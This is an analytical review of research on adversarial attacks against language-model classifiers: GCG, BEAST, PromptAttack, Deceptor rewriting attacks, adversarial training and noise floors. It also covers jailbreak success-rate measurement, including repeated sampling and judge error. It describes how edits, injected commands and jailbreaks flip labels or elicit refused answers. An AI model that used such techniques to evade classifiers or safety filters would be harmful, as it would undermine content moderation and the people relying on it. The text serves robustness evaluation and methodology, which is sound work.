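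These results give little basis for general advice on prompts. Adding examples to the prompt made Llama2-7B easier to attack on most tasks, and Xu, Kong and colleagues guess that examples confuse a small model. On GPT-3.5, examples lowered the attack success rate on MNLI but raised it on QNLI. The paper also states that role prompts always lower the success rate and could serve as a defence, but they made Llama2-7B easier to attack on SST-2 and QQP.

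Examples in the prompt do seem to help when the attack edits the instruction instead of the text being classified. Liu, Cong and colleagues tested instructions with typos, swapped words or random strings. On SST-2, these edits reduced the performance of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by 36.7% when the prompt had no examples, but by only 0.9% when it had three. The examples probably make the task clear even when the instruction is damaged. They gave almost no protection against edits to the text being classified, where the drop was 38.5% without examples and 36.1% with them.

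### Model size

Howe and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether larger models are harder to fool, in the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used two families of open models. Pythia has ten sizes, trained on the same data, which they turned into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is stronger and more recent, and they tested it from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of long film reviews.

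All three attacks add a short string to the end of the text and leave the rest alone:

- RandomToken, the baseline, adds ten random tokens and draws new ones until the label is wrong or it has made 1,280 attempts.
- GCG also adds ten tokens but uses the model's gradients to choose which to replace. On spam and film reviews it ran for ten rounds with 128 candidates each.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step.

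GCG's ten rounds of 128 candidates also make 1,280 attempts, so on these two tasks RandomToken is a fair baseline for GCG in the number of strings tried, though GCG also computes gradients. Adding a nonsense string after an email seldom changes whether the email is spam, and Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a random sample. Such strings would fail most of the fluency and grammar constraints used for synonym attacks, so the resulting rates come from a different search space than TextFooler's.

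Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG's median success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the success rate. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam. Results for the other two attacks on Pythia were similarly uneven. These are medians over at least three fine-tuning runs per model, so a single unusual checkpoint is unlikely to explain the results.

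Xu, Kong and colleagues found no benefit from size in Llama2 either. Texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself fooled the 7-billion-parameter model on 64.9% of inputs and the 13-billion-parameter model on 73.8%.

The attacker's computing budget had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues fitted this relation between the success rate *s* and the computation *k* spent on the attack:

log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* log₁₀(*k*) + *b*

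The fraction *s* / (1 − *s*) is the odds of success, and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the model, task and attack. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. If *a* is 1, a doubling raises the success rate from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. The gap between two models in percentage points therefore nearly disappears when the attack is very weak or very strong. Howe and colleagues avoided this by using ten rounds of GCG on some tasks and two on others, so their success rates can't be compared across tasks.

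### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training had a larger and more reliable effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They made the attack stronger as training went on because a fixed attack soon stopped working. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unedited texts usually held steady or improved, whereas adversarial training in the older TextFooler experiment lowered it by 15 points.

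Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but more total computation because each round used more. Any advantage they had at the start persisted but did not grow.

The low rates depend on where the attack puts its string. Models trained against strings at the end of the text also resisted BEAST, which puts its string there too. When the string was placed 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was placed at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model because it took a lot of compute. A result such as "under 5% after adversarial training" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the string's position.

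For any one model, the attacker still had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep GCG's success rate at 2%. Larger models took more computation to attack at a given level of training, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

### Edits that affect one model more than others

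A fixed set of edited texts is usually hardest for the model it was made against. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, measured this on 285 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four answer choices each. They used the word-replacement attack BAE to edit the question and instruction against one target model, then gave the edited questions to two other models. The table shows accuracy.

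| Edits made against | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original questions) | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52% | 60% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 64% | 47% |

Qwen2-7B has the highest accuracy on the original questions, but on the edits made against it, it scores below Llama-3.1-8B and about the same as Mistral-7B. In the table by Dubrovsky and colleagues, each target model loses 6 to 14 points more than the others, although they describe these differences as rarely above five points.

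They then added a constraint that accepts an edit only if the target gets the question wrong and the other two models get it right. When Mistral-7B was the target, its accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose to 71%. The constraint rejects any edit that fools the other two models, so their stable accuracy is not evidence of robustness. The results do show that edits that fool only the target exist for a fair number of questions.

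The largest falls in accuracy in this part of the paper are unreliable. For several of them, the paper subtracts accuracy on college chemistry questions alone from accuracy over all subjects, which produces apparent falls of up to 37 points.

Dubrovsky and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to some edits, but they always attacked the largest model in each comparison. When each model was the target, BAE cut the accuracy of Llama-3.2-11B from 69% to 52% and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 59% to 42%. Because both lost 17 points, these results are stronger evidence for an effect of being the target than for an effect of size.

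Edits can raise a score as well as lower it. In another experiment, a separate model learned to paraphrase questions so that Qwen2.5-7B would fail, and its paraphrases lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 71%. Training the paraphrasing model for the opposite goal raised Qwen's accuracy to 86%, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points. Whoever chooses the edited texts can therefore change a ranking in either direction, even if every edit looks harmless.

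### Classic edits on a model from 2026

JevAdvBench tests typed decision models, a newer kind of classifier that receives a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns probabilities for those answers instead of writing a reply. The best known is TypeSafe's Jev, which web services use for tasks such as blocking harmful requests. Hu and colleagues attacked version 1.13.0 with twelve methods on 862 questions and checked that every response came from that version. They then sent the texts edited in those attacks, without further changes, to eight open models of the same kind.

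The table gives success rates on decisions that were correct before the edit. The review in the third column removed edits that had changed the correct answer.

| Edit | Jev, before review | Jev, after review | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 41.2% | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Synonyms | 27.5% | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| Sentence paraphrase | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |
| New order of the answers | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0% to 4.9% |
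| Added argument for a wrong answer | 79.6% | 77.2% | 55.0% to 96.0% |
| Added command to give a wrong answer | 93.1% | 92.0% | 52.8% to 89.7% |

Synonyms, paraphrases and a new answer order had little effect on Jev's answers. Small query budgets don't obviously explain this, since the synonym attack could use 256 queries per question and the character attack 1,024. One of the published examples suggests that the edits had little effect because they kept the information Jev needed. In this example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a complete answer must provide. It chose "limit" with a confidence of 1.00, and rewording the question left that confidence unchanged. Adding an argument that the answer depends on the account balance introduced a new consideration, and Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

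The test design also keeps the rates for classic edits low. Without the review, the rate for synonyms would be three times as high. Language models re-examined a text under tighter rules only if it had fooled at least one model. Failed edits did not get this second check and stayed in the denominator, which probably makes the final rates somewhat too low. The choice of questions may also lower the rates. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is Jev's own stable answer from ten repeated runs, which three other models almost always confirmed. Small edits probably have little effect on questions that Jev answers the same way ten times.

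These low rates do not mean that Jev is robust in general. Across all twelve methods, the attacks flipped 46.3% of its correct decisions. A test with only synonyms and paraphrases would have missed most of these flips.

### Telling a real flip from random variation

Jev can give different answers to identical requests. Language models that write text often do the same, because they pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but a hosted model's answers can still vary when it is set to zero. Liu, Cong and colleagues used a temperature of zero for all the GPT models, but the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 still varied between runs in how well it followed the answer format.

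If a model sometimes errs at random, an attack can record a success that its edit did not cause. The risk grows with the number of queries, since most searches stop at the first wrong answer. Hu and colleagues sent unedited questions to Jev 2,388 times and got 4 wrong answers, an error rate of 0.17%. That sounds negligible, but their character attack needed a median of 578 queries for each successful search. If every question had the same 0.17% error rate, 578 queries with the unedited text would produce at least one wrong answer for about 62% of questions:

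1 − (1 − 4/2,388)⁵⁷⁸ ≈ 0.62

Hu and colleagues prevented this by separating the search from the measurement:

1. Before the search, they sent each unedited question twice and attacked it only if both answers were correct.
2. After the search, they kept the best edited text and made no further changes to it.
3. They then sent the edited text and the unedited question three times each.
4. They counted a success only if at least two of the three answers to the edited text were wrong and at least two of the three answers to the unedited question were correct.

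They call the 0.17% the noise floor, meaning the error rate the test records on unedited inputs. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.07% to 0.43%. Reordering the answers had the lowest success rate of any method, 2.4%, which is still well above the noise floor. This figure of 0.17% applies only to this model and these questions, all of which Jev had just answered correctly twice. The noise floor for the eight open models was between 0% and 0.27%, but it could be much higher for a prompted model classifying ambiguous film reviews.

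Requiring two wrong answers out of three removes most random errors but not all. If a model errs on a text with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least two errors in three calls is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. This is less than 1 in 100,000 when *p* is 0.17%, but 35% when *p* is 40%, as for a review that the model classifies almost at random. A few texts like that may not show up in an average error rate, so each text needs its own unedited reruns.

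When the noise floor is too high to ignore, a tester can correct for it. Let *s* be the reported success rate, and *e* the share of attacked inputs that would count as flipped if the tester put the unedited text through the same final check. If random errors and the effect of the edit are independent:

share flipped by the edit = (*s* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

For Jev, with the error rate per call as a cautious value for *e*, the correction lowers the success rate for synonyms from 9.1% to 8.9%. With a noise floor of 5%, the same 9.1% would fall to 4.3%.

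Three runs per text are enough for an average over hundreds of texts, but they are weak evidence about any single text. Suppose the model classifies the original text correctly in all three runs and the edited version incorrectly in all three. If the edit had no effect, three wrong answers among six would all come from the edited version 1 time in 20. With five runs of each version, the chance that all five wrong answers come from the edited version is 1 in 252, so a paper that presents one striking example as proof of a weakness should run each version at least five times.

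## An attack that scored 48% in 2023 and about 1% in 2025

PromptAttack, introduced by Xu, Kong and colleagues in 2023, succeeded on an average of 48.3% of inputs against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues published a test that used PromptAttack as a baseline against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its success rate was between 0% and 1.2%, while their own two attacks reached 25% to 100% on the same texts. They conclude that modern language models are "not easily misled by minor perturbations or noise". That may be true, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the results to establish it.

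### The two attacks from 2025

Sultana and colleagues call their attacks Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor. Each attack usually uses one language model for every role, with a different prompt for each role.

In Dynamic Deceptor, the model first labels the text. If the label is correct, the model explains why, turns that explanation into rewriting instructions, and writes a new text. It then labels the new text and scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack succeeds if the label is now wrong and the score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the model uses the results in another round, up to eight rounds in total.

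Static Deceptor leaves out the reasons and the tailored instructions. The only feedback the model gets is whether its last text changed the label and whether it was similar enough. This reduces the average cost per input on GPT-4o to 1.5 cents, compared with 7 cents for Dynamic Deceptor.

The inputs were 100 spam text messages, 300 texts from a second spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments, and 100 false political statements from the LIAR dataset. The success rates below are percentages of the inputs that the victim model labelled correctly before the attack.

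| Texts | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | GPT-4o: Static | GPT-4o: Dynamic | Llama 3: PromptAttack | Llama 3: Static | Llama 3: Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% | 0% | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Second spam collection | 0% | 44.1% | 47.4% | 0% | 75.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful tweets | 0% | 92.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
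| False statements | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each of PromptAttack's three non-zero success rates corresponds to a single text, so it succeeded three times in about 1,300 attacks across both models and all five collections.

### The two tests side by side

| Condition | PromptAttack in 2023 | PromptAttack in 2025 | The two Deceptor attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim models | GPT-3.5 (March 2023), Llama 2 7B and 13B | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B |
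| Tasks | Film-review sentiment, question pairs, sentence pairs | Spam, hateful tweets, toxic comments, false statements | Same as PromptAttack in 2025 |
| Classes attacked | All | Harmful class only | Harmful class only |
| Number of inputs | Not stated | 100 per collection, 300 for one | 100 per collection, 300 for one |
| Task prompts | Average over four types | One per model and task, chosen for high accuracy | One per model and task, chosen for high accuracy |
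| Similarity filter | BERTScore of at least 0.92 to 0.94, and a word limit for small edits | None | Score of at least 7 out of 10 from GPT-4o, or 6 from Llama 3 |
| Tries per input | 9 | 9 | Up to 8 |
| Feedback between tries | None | None | After every failed try |
| Extent of the edit | Seven small edits, two rewrites of a sentence | Seven small edits, two rewrites of a sentence | Any rewrite |

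A few of these differences can't explain why PromptAttack did so much worse in 2025. Sultana and colleagues removed its similarity filter to let it run at full strength. Without the filter, PromptAttack averaged 59.2% on GPT-3.5 in 2023, so the drop to explain is from 59%, not 48%, to less than 1%.

Small samples can't explain the drop either. For one success in 87 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.2% to 6.2%. In 2023, even PromptAttack's weakest edit, which replaced up to two words with synonyms, succeeded on an average of 6.8% of inputs when the model had examples to follow. In 2025, all nine edits combined succeeded less often than that.

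The effect of the task prompt is less certain. On GPT-3.5, the version of PromptAttack with examples scored at least 32% with every type of prompt, but on Llama 2 7B a plain instruction brought it below 5% on two tasks. A rate near zero is therefore possible even on an old and fairly weak model, with some combinations of prompt and task.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Some evidence supports Sultana and colleagues' explanation. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) ran the same attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 was generally easier to fool. But one of the attacks succeeded on 28% to 58% of inputs against GPT-4, depending on the task.

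Newer models may also make fewer random errors. *SECA* (2025) gave unedited exam questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and counted a question as a success for the attacker if any of several answers was false. The table shows the results for four subjects.

| Answers per question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% to 18% | 0% to 2% |
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 0% to 10% |
| 30 | 18% to 75% | 0% to 17% |

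When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered unedited exam questions ten times each, it gave at least one false answer to between a tenth and more than half of them. PromptAttack has the model under attack label nine texts per input, and Xu, Kong and colleagues left GPT-3.5's sampling settings at their defaults. Some of the 48.3% may therefore be random errors that GPT-3.5 would also have made on the original texts. A model that answered more consistently would lower the success rate even if it handled edits no better. The exam results can't be used to estimate how much of the 48.3% was random, because answering exam questions is a different task.

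Other results count against the explanation. Liu, Cong and colleagues found that updated versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen were no more robust to adversarial texts than the versions they replaced. Word-changing attacks tested by Guo and colleagues and by Wang, Liang and colleagues also fooled GPT-4o on many short film reviews. Those attacks probably change more words than most of PromptAttack's edits do, but the results suggest that GPT-4o would make more than a few errors on film reviews.

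The choice of task could also explain much of the fall. Xu, Kong and colleagues tested other classifiers, including fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, on the texts that GPT-3.5 had written to fool itself.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.2% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 78.4% | 74.9% |
| QQP | 39.6% | 40.0% | 63.0% | 32.9% | 28.5% |
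| MNLI, matched | 46.0% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 44.1% | 81.4% | 81.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| RTE | 36.1% | 44.1% | 45.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| QNLI | 49.0% | 54.5% | 85.4% | 30.1% | 26.9% |

The success rate against RoBERTa ranges from 20% to 75% depending on the task. On matched MNLI, it ranges from 22% to 81% depending on the model. Changing either the task or the model can move the rate by more than 50 points, so if a test changes both, readers can't tell which caused the difference.

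The inputs in 2025 were also unusually clear cases. Sultana and colleagues chose comments rated as severely toxic and statements rated "Pants on Fire", the most extreme grade of falsehood in LIAR. They note that the victim model labels such texts more accurately, which makes attacks on them less likely to succeed. A film review that is "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still "heartwarming" is close to the line between positive and negative, and adding a meaningless user name at the end was enough to change GPT-3.5's label. By contrast, a comment with six swear words is still obviously toxic after two of them are misspelt.

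For the false statements, the attack made small edits to the statement itself but could not change the other evidence the classifier saw, which was the speaker, the party and a count of the speaker's earlier false claims.

### Reasons to doubt the near-zero result

The near-zero rates are also hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. Sultana and colleagues tested a defence in which GPT-4o paraphrased each adversarial text before the victim classifier labelled it. This rarely restored the correct label on hateful or toxic texts. They explain that language models tend to avoid producing hateful text, so an ordinary paraphrase often neutralises it.

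PromptAttack succeeded on none of the roughly 93 hateful tweets and none of the 100 toxic comments. Static Deceptor, which also asks GPT-4o for a rewrite, succeeded on 92% of the tweets and 75% of the comments. One of PromptAttack's nine edits is a paraphrase, and its prompt also asks for a text that would get a different label. If GPT-4o often neutralises hateful tweets when it paraphrases them, PromptAttack should have changed the label on some of them, especially with no filter to reject heavy rewriting.

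The feedback rounds don't remove this difficulty. Sultana and colleagues report that Dynamic Deceptor already had a notable success rate before any feedback, and it had at most eight tries, while PromptAttack had nine. The freedom to rewrite and the more specific instructions probably matter more than the number of tries.

Llama 3's results on the false statements are just as odd. It mislabelled 31 of the 100 unedited statements, so it was presumably unsure about some of the other 69, yet PromptAttack's nine edits changed none of those labels. Both Deceptor attacks succeeded on all 69, as did CombinedAttack, a prompt injection that adds a command to the text.

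The drop could have several causes. The example edits in PromptAttack's request may have limited the model to tiny changes, even when it was supposed to paraphrase. GPT-4o may have refused to rewrite hateful texts, and the test may have counted refusals as failures. The baseline may also have been run incorrectly. The paper shows none of the texts that PromptAttack produced and does not mention refusals, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Running the same code on one of the models from 2023 would have shown whether it could reproduce the earlier success rates.

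### What counted as a success for the new attacks

The high success rates for the two Deceptor attacks need as much scrutiny as the low ones for PromptAttack. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the wrong label and a language model scored the altered text as similar enough to the original. Nobody systematically checked whether the original label still applied to the altered text.

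This matters most for hateful and toxic texts. In one published example, a tweet rates a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and calls her an insulting name. The model wrote itself an instruction to remove any hateful or offensive language and make the tweet "respectful and non-objectifying". The rewrite keeps the rating but calls her "this person". In another example, an abusive comment full of swearing becomes a firm but clean complaint that someone is harming Wikipedia's credibility. A classifier that labels these rewrites inoffensive may well be right.

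Sultana and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Inspecting their results by hand, they found "certain neutralizing effects". The rewritten hateful and toxic texts seemed less aggressive, and whether they were still offensive often depended on the context. They also point out that classifiers are oversensitive to slang. One toxicity detector gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence that tells people not to use an insult. A classifier that relies on particular words could miss a rewrite that drops those words but is still abusive, which would be a real error. Only a label check can separate such errors from cases where the text has become polite.

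The spam rewrites often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with a placeholder. Sultana and colleagues point out that a real attacker could put these details back by hand. But the test measured the classifier's label without them, and a restored link might make the classifier recognise the message as spam.

Many of these successes would not count under PromptAttack's own standard. Its filter required a BERTScore of at least 0.92, while the rewrites averaged 0.85 to 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.80 to 0.89 for Llama 3, depending on the collection. The two papers therefore counted very different edits as successes, though the lower scores don't show that the rewrites were bad, because BERTScore is a poor measure of meaning.

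The success rate also depended on which model wrote and judged the rewrites. A separate test used GPT-4o for both tasks and kept Llama 3 as the model under attack.

| Texts, with Llama 3 as the victim | Llama 3 writes and judges | GPT-4o writes and judges |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Second spam collection | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Hateful tweets | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 53.0% |
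| False statements | 100% | 60.9% |

The victim and the texts are the same in both columns, but the rates are between 6 and 39 points lower with GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues suggest that the two models may classify toxicity differently. The rates are probably also lower because GPT-4o is a stricter judge, since they had found its similarity scores more reliable than Llama 3's. If so, a better judge would have rejected some of the rewrites behind the 100% rate on false statements.

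The rewrites also changed the output of other classifiers. A separate hate-speech model changed its label for every successful rewrite of a hateful tweet, which Sultana and colleagues take as evidence that the attack transfers well. But we would also expect a 100% transfer rate if the rewrites were no longer hateful, because every good classifier should then change its label.

A label check would probably reduce the new attacks' lead without removing it. If three quarters of the successful rewrites of hateful tweets had become inoffensive, Dynamic Deceptor's success rate on GPT-4o would fall from 96.8% to about 24%, still far above zero.

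### The same attack at 75% and 69%

Sultana and colleagues report Dynamic Deceptor's results on GPT-4o twice, in the main comparison and in a test of different similarity thresholds. The main comparison used a threshold of 7, so its rates should match the other test's rates at that threshold.

| Texts | Main results, threshold 7 | Threshold test, 7 | Threshold test, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
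| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| False statements | 65.5% | 59.5% | 70.9% |

Two of the rates match and two differ by six points. The paper does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the rates come from separate runs and GPT-4o writes a different text each time. If every attack on the 100 toxic comments had an independent 72% chance of success, two runs would differ by six or more successes over a third of the time. The results for the defences appear to come from another count, because their percentages for toxic comments fit 73 successful rewrites.

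Differences of a few points in this paper therefore mean little. On toxic comments, two runs at the same threshold differ by more than thresholds of 5 and 7 do within the second test. On false statements, Dynamic Deceptor is two points ahead of Static Deceptor in the main results, but it would be almost four points behind if the other run were used. Its only large advantage on GPT-4o is on SMS spam, where it succeeded on 51 of 99 messages and Static Deceptor succeeded on 25.

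The victim model's labels also seem to have varied. The published percentages for GPT-4o on false statements fit denominators of 84, 86 and 87, although the 100 statements were always the same. GPT-4o probably labelled a few of the unedited statements correctly in one run and incorrectly in another.

This variation is far too small to explain PromptAttack's fall from 59% to less than 1%. But it makes the single success in 87 attacks on these statements more surprising, because nine tries with slightly edited texts should have succeeded on a few of the statements whose labels change from run to run even without edits.

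### Why Llama 2 13B was left out

Llama 2 13B was one of the models attacked in the PromptAttack paper, so it could have provided a point of comparison between the two studies. Sultana and colleagues tested its accuracy on their inputs but did not attack it.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Second spam collection | 95% | 99% | 99% |
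| Hateful tweets | 93% | 89% | 16% |
| Toxic comments | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| False statements | 87% | 69% | 2% |

They chose the larger Llama 3 because Llama 2's accuracy was not consistently high. This was the right decision for three of the collections. With Llama 2, only 16 hateful tweets and two false statements would have been left to attack, and two statements are too few for a meaningful success rate.

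On both spam collections, however, Llama 2 13B was about as accurate as the newer models. Attacking it on those texts would have shown whether PromptAttack still works on an older model when the task is spam detection. But all the inputs were harmful texts, so a model that labels every message as spam would also score 100%. Before attacking Llama 2, a tester would need to check that it recognises ordinary messages too.

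### Four runs that would separate the causes

Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 test exactly, because Microsoft lists the March 2023 version among its retired models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the November 2023 version. The Llama models are a better choice because anyone can download their weights. Four runs of 100 texts each would be enough to distinguish the main explanations. The three of these runs that use PromptAttack should have no similarity filter, as in 2025.

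| Attack | Victim | Texts | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | Llama 2 13B | Film reviews | Whether the code reproduces the unfiltered rate of 99.7% from 2023 |
| PromptAttack | Llama 3 70B | Film reviews | The effect of a newer model on an old task |
| PromptAttack | Llama 2 13B | SMS spam | The effect of a new task on an older model |
| Static Deceptor, changing at most 15% of the words | Llama 3 70B | SMS spam | The effect of limiting how much the attack can rewrite |

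If the code fails to reproduce the old result, the near-zero rates from 2025 probably come from a fault in the baseline. If it succeeds, the next two runs separate the effect of the model from that of the task. A low rate for Llama 3 on film reviews and a high one for Llama 2 on spam would support the explanation that newer models resist small edits. The opposite pattern would mean that the choice of texts caused the fall. Two low rates would mean that either a newer model or clearer texts are enough to cause the fall, while two high rates would mean that it takes both.

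Llama 3 70B is both newer and larger than Llama 2 13B, so these runs would not separate the effects of age and size. Llama 2 also has a 70-billion-parameter version, but the PromptAttack paper has no results for it to check the code against.

The fourth run applies the word limit to Static Deceptor to test where the new attacks' advantage comes from. With unlimited rewriting, Static Deceptor succeeded against Llama 3 on 74% of the SMS spam. If its success rate stays high under the limit, feedback is enough to make small edits work. If the rate falls to nearly zero, the advantage came from rewriting the whole message.

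Two checks would need no further attacks. Each victim model should label the unedited texts nine times, to show how many apparent successes are random errors. People should also label the successful edited texts without seeing the originals. The three PromptAttack runs need about 5,400 calls to the models, which a research group that can run a 70-billion-parameter model could easily make.

Running PromptAttack on film reviews with GPT-4o would be useful, but there is little time left to do it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers. According to an October thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that access ends on 14 January 2027.

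## Designing a comparison that supports its claim

The two PromptAttack tests, from 2023 and 2025, differ in so many conditions that readers can't tell what caused the fall from 59% to nearly zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains what a sound comparison of two success rates requires. The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a language model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, but most of the argument also applies to text classifiers.

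### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These figures are useful because they estimate survival among everyone who might take the drugs. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other would be a mistake however many patients took part, because the two figures estimate different quantities.

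An attack success rate is an estimate of a quantity defined by a threat model. A threat model has three parts: the exact criterion for success, the population of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions, such as access and resources. For a spam filter, the criterion might be that the filter passes a message that is still spam. The population might be all the spam texts sent this year, and the conditions might be label-only access, 100 queries and one changed character per keyword.

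A comparison of two rates supports a claim about attacks or models if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the test measures each quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first requirement conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. If a comparison fails either requirement, a larger sample will not fix it.

On film reviews, PromptAttack succeeds 22% of the time with its best single edit and 56% of the time when it can try all nine. These rates measure different quantities, so only the second can be compared with the rate of another attack that gets nine tries.

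### The repeated-sampling experiment

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and succeeded if the answer a scoring model chose was harmful. The older method got one answer per request. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would still contain at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

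To find out whether the sampling settings mattered, researchers sent the model each of 100 harmful requests 49 times per setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

This can happen because the same single-answer success rate can arise in different ways. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, 20% succeed at least once, whether the model gives one answer or 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance each time, the rate for one answer is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49. Raising the temperature moved the model some way from the first case towards the second. It lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. The pattern was less clear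 on the smaller Llama 2 7B, where the rate for a single answer also rose noticeably with temperature.

They then tested a baseline from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. That study had given each method about 50 tries. The baseline, which sent the requests unaltered, got only one try and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. With 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0, it succeeded 83% of the time. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different programs to judge the answers.

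The effect also appears at ordinary temperatures, not only at the unusually high setting of 2.0. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.8, the default of a popular program for running open models. By the strictest of their three measures, Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 plain requests when asked once, and with half when asked 100 times. An informal reading of the answers put the latter figure at about 42%.

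### What carries over to classifiers

Each baseline needs as many tries as the attack gets, but the right baseline depends on the classifier. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it, and the baseline is random edits. A prompted classifier can give the same text different labels, so it needs a second baseline in which the tester resends the unedited text.

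Success is easier to define in classifier tests than in jailbreak tests, because a program can detect a changed label, whereas deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Tamber and colleagues chose to study models that score texts partly for this reason. The difficult judgement for classifiers is whether the original label still applies to the edited text. The person or model that checks this has the same role as the judge in a jailbreak test.

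An imperfect judge can create a difference between two models that are equally robust. With *α* for the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = *α* × (share of real successes that the judge accepts) + (1 − *α*) × (share of failures that the judge accepts)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge accepted 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a judge, and the tester has to check the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

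Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found gaps of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes part of one many-try attack's reported gain to judge errors. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. For a classifier, these should include both edits the checker accepted and edits it rejected, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both affect the rate.

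The test texts also have to fit the threat model. In the study of 17 methods, Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy in question, but seven were borderline and two were harmless. Classifier datasets can have a similar fault. If a dataset wrongly labels a mild complaint as toxic and the model agrees, an attack that changes the model's label to harmless counts as a success, even though the new label is correct.

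They also object to ranking a model's weaknesses by category when nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across categories. For the same reason, attack success rates of 40% on film reviews and 20% on spam do not show that a model resists attacks better on spam. The comparison makes more sense if both samples come from texts the model receives in actual use.

### Claims about attacks

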